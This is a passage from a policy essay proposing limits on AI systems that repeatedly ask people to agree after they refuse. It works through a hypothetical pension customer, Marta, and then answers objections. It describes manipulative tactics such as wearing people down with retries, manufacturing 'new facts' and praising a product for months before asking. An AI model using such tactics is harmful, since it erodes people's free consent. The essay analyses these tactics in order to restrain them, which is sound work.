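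After a person refuses a second time, the operator has to stop asking. If the request is small, the operator may ask again after 12 months, the period in California's rule on data sales. If the request is large, the operator has to wait until the person raises the subject herself. This rule answers Justice Stevens's objection to fixed waits, because a person who knows that her second no is final has no reason to think refusing is pointless.

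#### A new fact

The operator may reopen a closed matter once if a material new fact arises after the refusal. The fact must change the proposal or the person's situation enough that someone who had refused might reasonably decide differently. A better argument from the same facts doesn't qualify.

As under the American debt-collection rule, the operator can't rely on urgency it created itself. A company may report that it has cut its fees, but it may not attach a deadline to the cut. It must report the change in fixed wording and ask only whether the person would like to talk about it.

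#### One operator, one asker

Attempts by any of an operator's assistants, employees, apps or paid partners go toward a single count. The Australian 30-day bar already applies to the company rather than the individual seller. A shared count matters more for AI because an operator can create a new agent in seconds. Mowshowitz notes a related principle for the model itself in the new Model Spec: OpenAI doesn't want it to get around a restriction by delegating the task.

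The operator must also store refusals outside the conversation, because a refusal from three weeks ago could easily disappear from it. OpenAI warns that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software shortens it and prioritizes the newest and most relevant parts.

#### Changing the limit

The person can tighten the limit at any time by telling the operator never to ask again, as with a do-not-call request. She can also loosen the limit, but only on her own initiative, just as a Californian can end the 12-month wait early only on her own initiative. If the assistant were allowed to suggest loosening it, the assistant would start by asking for permission to persist.

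A person's invitation for an AI to persist has to name a subject, and it expires after three months unless she renews it. If she doesn't specify a number of retries, the AI may make three, with no wait between them. The three-month and three-retry limits are guesses at what people usually mean when they ask an AI to keep trying to persuade them.

#### Confirming a late yes

A late yes is one that comes after a refusal. If the matter is large, a late yes has no effect until the person gives a second yes at least 14 days later. In the meantime, the operator may answer the person's questions but may not send anything else about the proposal. This rule adapts the American model statute that required a second yes for doorstep sales.

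The prompt for the second yes is a fixed text that the persuading system didn't write. It might read: "On 3 May you agreed to move your savings, after declining earlier. Do you still want this? If you answer no, or don't answer, nothing will happen and we won't ask again."

An operator that has broken the limit is not allowed to send this prompt. It has to pay for an independent adviser to read the log, talk to the person and ask the question instead. Otherwise, the operator would have little to lose by making extra requests.

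If a person refuses and later brings the subject up again herself, like a suspect who goes back to the police, the AI doesn't need to confirm her yes unless she is agreeing to something permanent.

#### Records and proof

The operator keeps a record of each request and refusal and has to prove that it stayed within the limit. This rule is stricter than the English presumption of undue influence, which shifts only the burden of producing evidence. It seems fair because the operator holds the log and chose to keep asking. The log often can't show whether someone was convinced or worn down, and if neither side can prove which happened, the operator should lose.

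*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) uses audit logs as an example of a measure that improves accountability but creates privacy risks. A one-line record of each refusal is enough for small matters, but for large ones the operator should keep the messages until the agreement can no longer be challenged.

#### Scaling the limit

How strict the limit should be depends on what is at stake and how easily the person could undo it.

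| | Small and easy to undo | Large or costly to undo | Serious and permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | App notifications | Moving retirement savings | Selling one's medical history |
| Retries after a refusal | One | One | None |
| Wait before the retry | 30 days | Six months | Does not apply |
| After the last refusal | Closed for 12 months | Closed until the person raises it | Closed until the person raises it |
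| When a late yes takes effect | At once, with one-tap cancellation | After a second yes at least 14 days later | After a second yes at least 30 days later, and a talk with an independent adviser |

The made-up customers give a rough idea of what the limit would do. Suppose 500 of them want the fund and 500 don't, and the chances of a yes to each request are 60% and 10%, as before. Eight requests with no confirmation get a yes from practically all of the first group and 285 of the second. If the company makes only two requests, and 80% of the willing customers and 20% of the unwilling ones confirm a yes to the second request, it moves the savings of 396 people who want the fund and 59 who don't.

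The limit therefore spares 226 people an unwanted transfer. It also delays or prevents 104 wanted transfers, although those customers can still ask for one themselves. Of the 59 remaining unwanted transfers, 50 come from people who said yes to the first request, which the limit doesn't affect.

### Marta's case under the limit

Marta's savings case belongs in the middle column. She could properly have received one retry, but all seven came within three weeks, which was far too early even for that one. Her yes is *presumed invalid until confirmed*, and because the company broke the limit, only an independent adviser can ask her to confirm it. This presumption governs what the company may do. If one of the arguments convinced her, her yes may have been morally valid from the start, but the company may not assume so.

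In variant A, the assistant repeats one argument eight times. Her yes has the same status, and she is less likely to confirm it. The adviser should ask her what she saw in the argument the eighth time that she had missed the first seven times.

The fee cut in variant B is a material new fact, so the company could have reopened the matter to report it. The other retries still broke the limit, and the yes is again presumed invalid until an adviser confirms it. If the company had made only its first request and then reported the cut in neutral terms, its own prompt to confirm would have been enough. Confirmation would still be useful in that case because the wait gives any feeling that she owes the company a concession time to fade.

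In variant C, Marta's instruction to challenge her counts as an invitation to persist. It didn't specify a number, so it covers three retries, and a yes to any of those would be valid immediately. She agreed at the seventh, after the invitation had run out. Unless she had renewed it, her yes is presumed invalid until confirmed.

Her yes in variant D is invalid because she agreed only to end the conversations, though Millum would probably disagree. But the company doesn't know her reason when she agrees, so it must treat her yes like any other late yes. After two quiet weeks, someone asks whether she still wants the transfer and tells her that a no will end the matter. Agreeing no longer gains her anything, and if she refuses or ignores the question, her money stays where it is.

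If the company had followed the rules, Marta would have refused, heard nothing for six months, and then received one more request. If she had agreed then and confirmed two weeks later, her yes would have been valid, even if an argument the assistant had tailored to her first refusal changed her mind.

### Objections

#### Persistence can help people

Many smokers give up only after someone has nagged them for years. Would the limit silence a chatbot that encourages people to quit?

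Someone who signs up for a quit-smoking program has invited it to persist and can set the terms. The limit on retries also doesn't apply to most encouragement, because an AI that tells a smoker "please try to stop" isn't requesting her permission for anything. If she gives in, the operator gains no right to do anything to her or take anything from her.

Medical treatment is different because it does need consent. A patient's worsening condition counts as a new fact, but one reopening could be too few for someone who is seriously ill. The objection succeeds here, so the limit needs an exemption for cases where a refusal puts the person's life or health at serious risk and the operator gains nothing from a yes. Without the second condition, any insurer could claim the exemption by saying that its customers are in danger without more cover. The exemption would lift the cap on retries, but a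 patient who says yes only to stop the requests still hasn't validly consented.

#### The limit is paternalistic

The limit restricts the operator and leaves the person free to raise the subject whenever she likes, invite more arguments or agree at the first request. It also applies whoever the person is. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) criticise rules that protect listed groups such as older adults. They argue that no such list is ever complete, that the label can stigmatise people, and that it gives others an excuse to override someone's own account of what she needs. The proposed rules depend instead on what the operator is asking for, so they are the same for Marta as for a man of thirty.

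The two-week wait is harder to defend to someone who is as sure of her decision as the angry home buyers of the 1970s. Letting her waive it in the same conversation would defeat its purpose, but she could waive it through an independent adviser, which would take an hour instead of two weeks. With that change, the delay seems reasonable when the decision is large and she had earlier said no.

#### Companies can manufacture new facts

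A company that wants to reopen a matter could create a reason to do so by cutting its fees by a hundredth of a percent, raising them in spring and cutting them in autumn, or renaming the fund. Jones and Bergen observe that the selective use of facts may blur the line between rational and manipulative persuasion, and a company with a hundred products can always find a true fact to cite.

This would defeat an unlimited exception, so the proposal allows only one reopening. Two more changes would make the exception harder to abuse. If the operator created the new fact, it should have to offer the same terms to its existing customers, which would make a price cut made just to reopen the conversation expensive. The person should also be able to choose her own trigger when she refuses, such as "tell me if the fees fall below half a percent". The operator would have to keep her answer from the persuading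 system, which could otherwise use it to tailor its arguments.

#### One request may be enough

A very good persuader doesn't need retries. Suppose an assistant could get a yes from 48% of unwilling customers at the first request, matching the share of opponents whose opinions AI models changed in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Even if every willing customer agreed, a yes would be only about 2.1 times as likely from someone who wanted the fund as from someone who didn't, compared with 6 times in the earlier example.

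Most of these people would probably have been convinced, so their consent would be valid, but much of their conviction would fade after the money was transferred. Limiting the number of requests does not address this, so the objection succeeds.

For large or permanent matters, a first yes should also need confirming if it follows persuasion by an AI whose operator profits from the agreement. Unless the person asks to hear more, each request should last no more than, say, 15 minutes and proceed at roughly the human pace that removed the AI's lead over coached debaters. Both rules would slow down people who were going to agree anyway, so they should probably not apply to small matters.

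#### Persuasion without a request

For a year, an assistant could mention the fund approvingly whenever Marta checked her payments, without asking for anything. It could then make a single request and get a yes. Jones and Bergen cite psychological research suggesting that people find a claim more believable when they have encountered it before. They also point out that a language model can hold back an argument until it has enough information about someone to present the argument effectively.

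Xu and colleagues describe the same problem in emotional relationships with chatbots. In the cases that worry them, each reply is warm and appropriate by itself, but harm comes from how the relationship develops. Among other things, they want systems to recognise when a person's decisions are gradually being shaped without her noticing.

The proposal partly addresses this objection. Once Marta has refused, praise for the fund counts as a request if the company intends it to get a yes. But before the first request she hasn't refused anything, so the company has nothing to count. This is the most serious of the five objections, and changing the numbers would not answer it.

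Separating service from recruitment, as research ethics tries to, might limit slow persuasion. A pension company could use one assistant to manage payments and another to sell, and bar the first from discussing optional products unless the customer asks. Regulators could then check for slow persuasion with an experiment. For a year before asking customers to buy an optional fund, the company would remove all mention of it for a randomly chosen group. An outside body would then survey both groups. If the customers who had heard the fund praised liked it better but understood it no better, the payments assistant had been persuading them.
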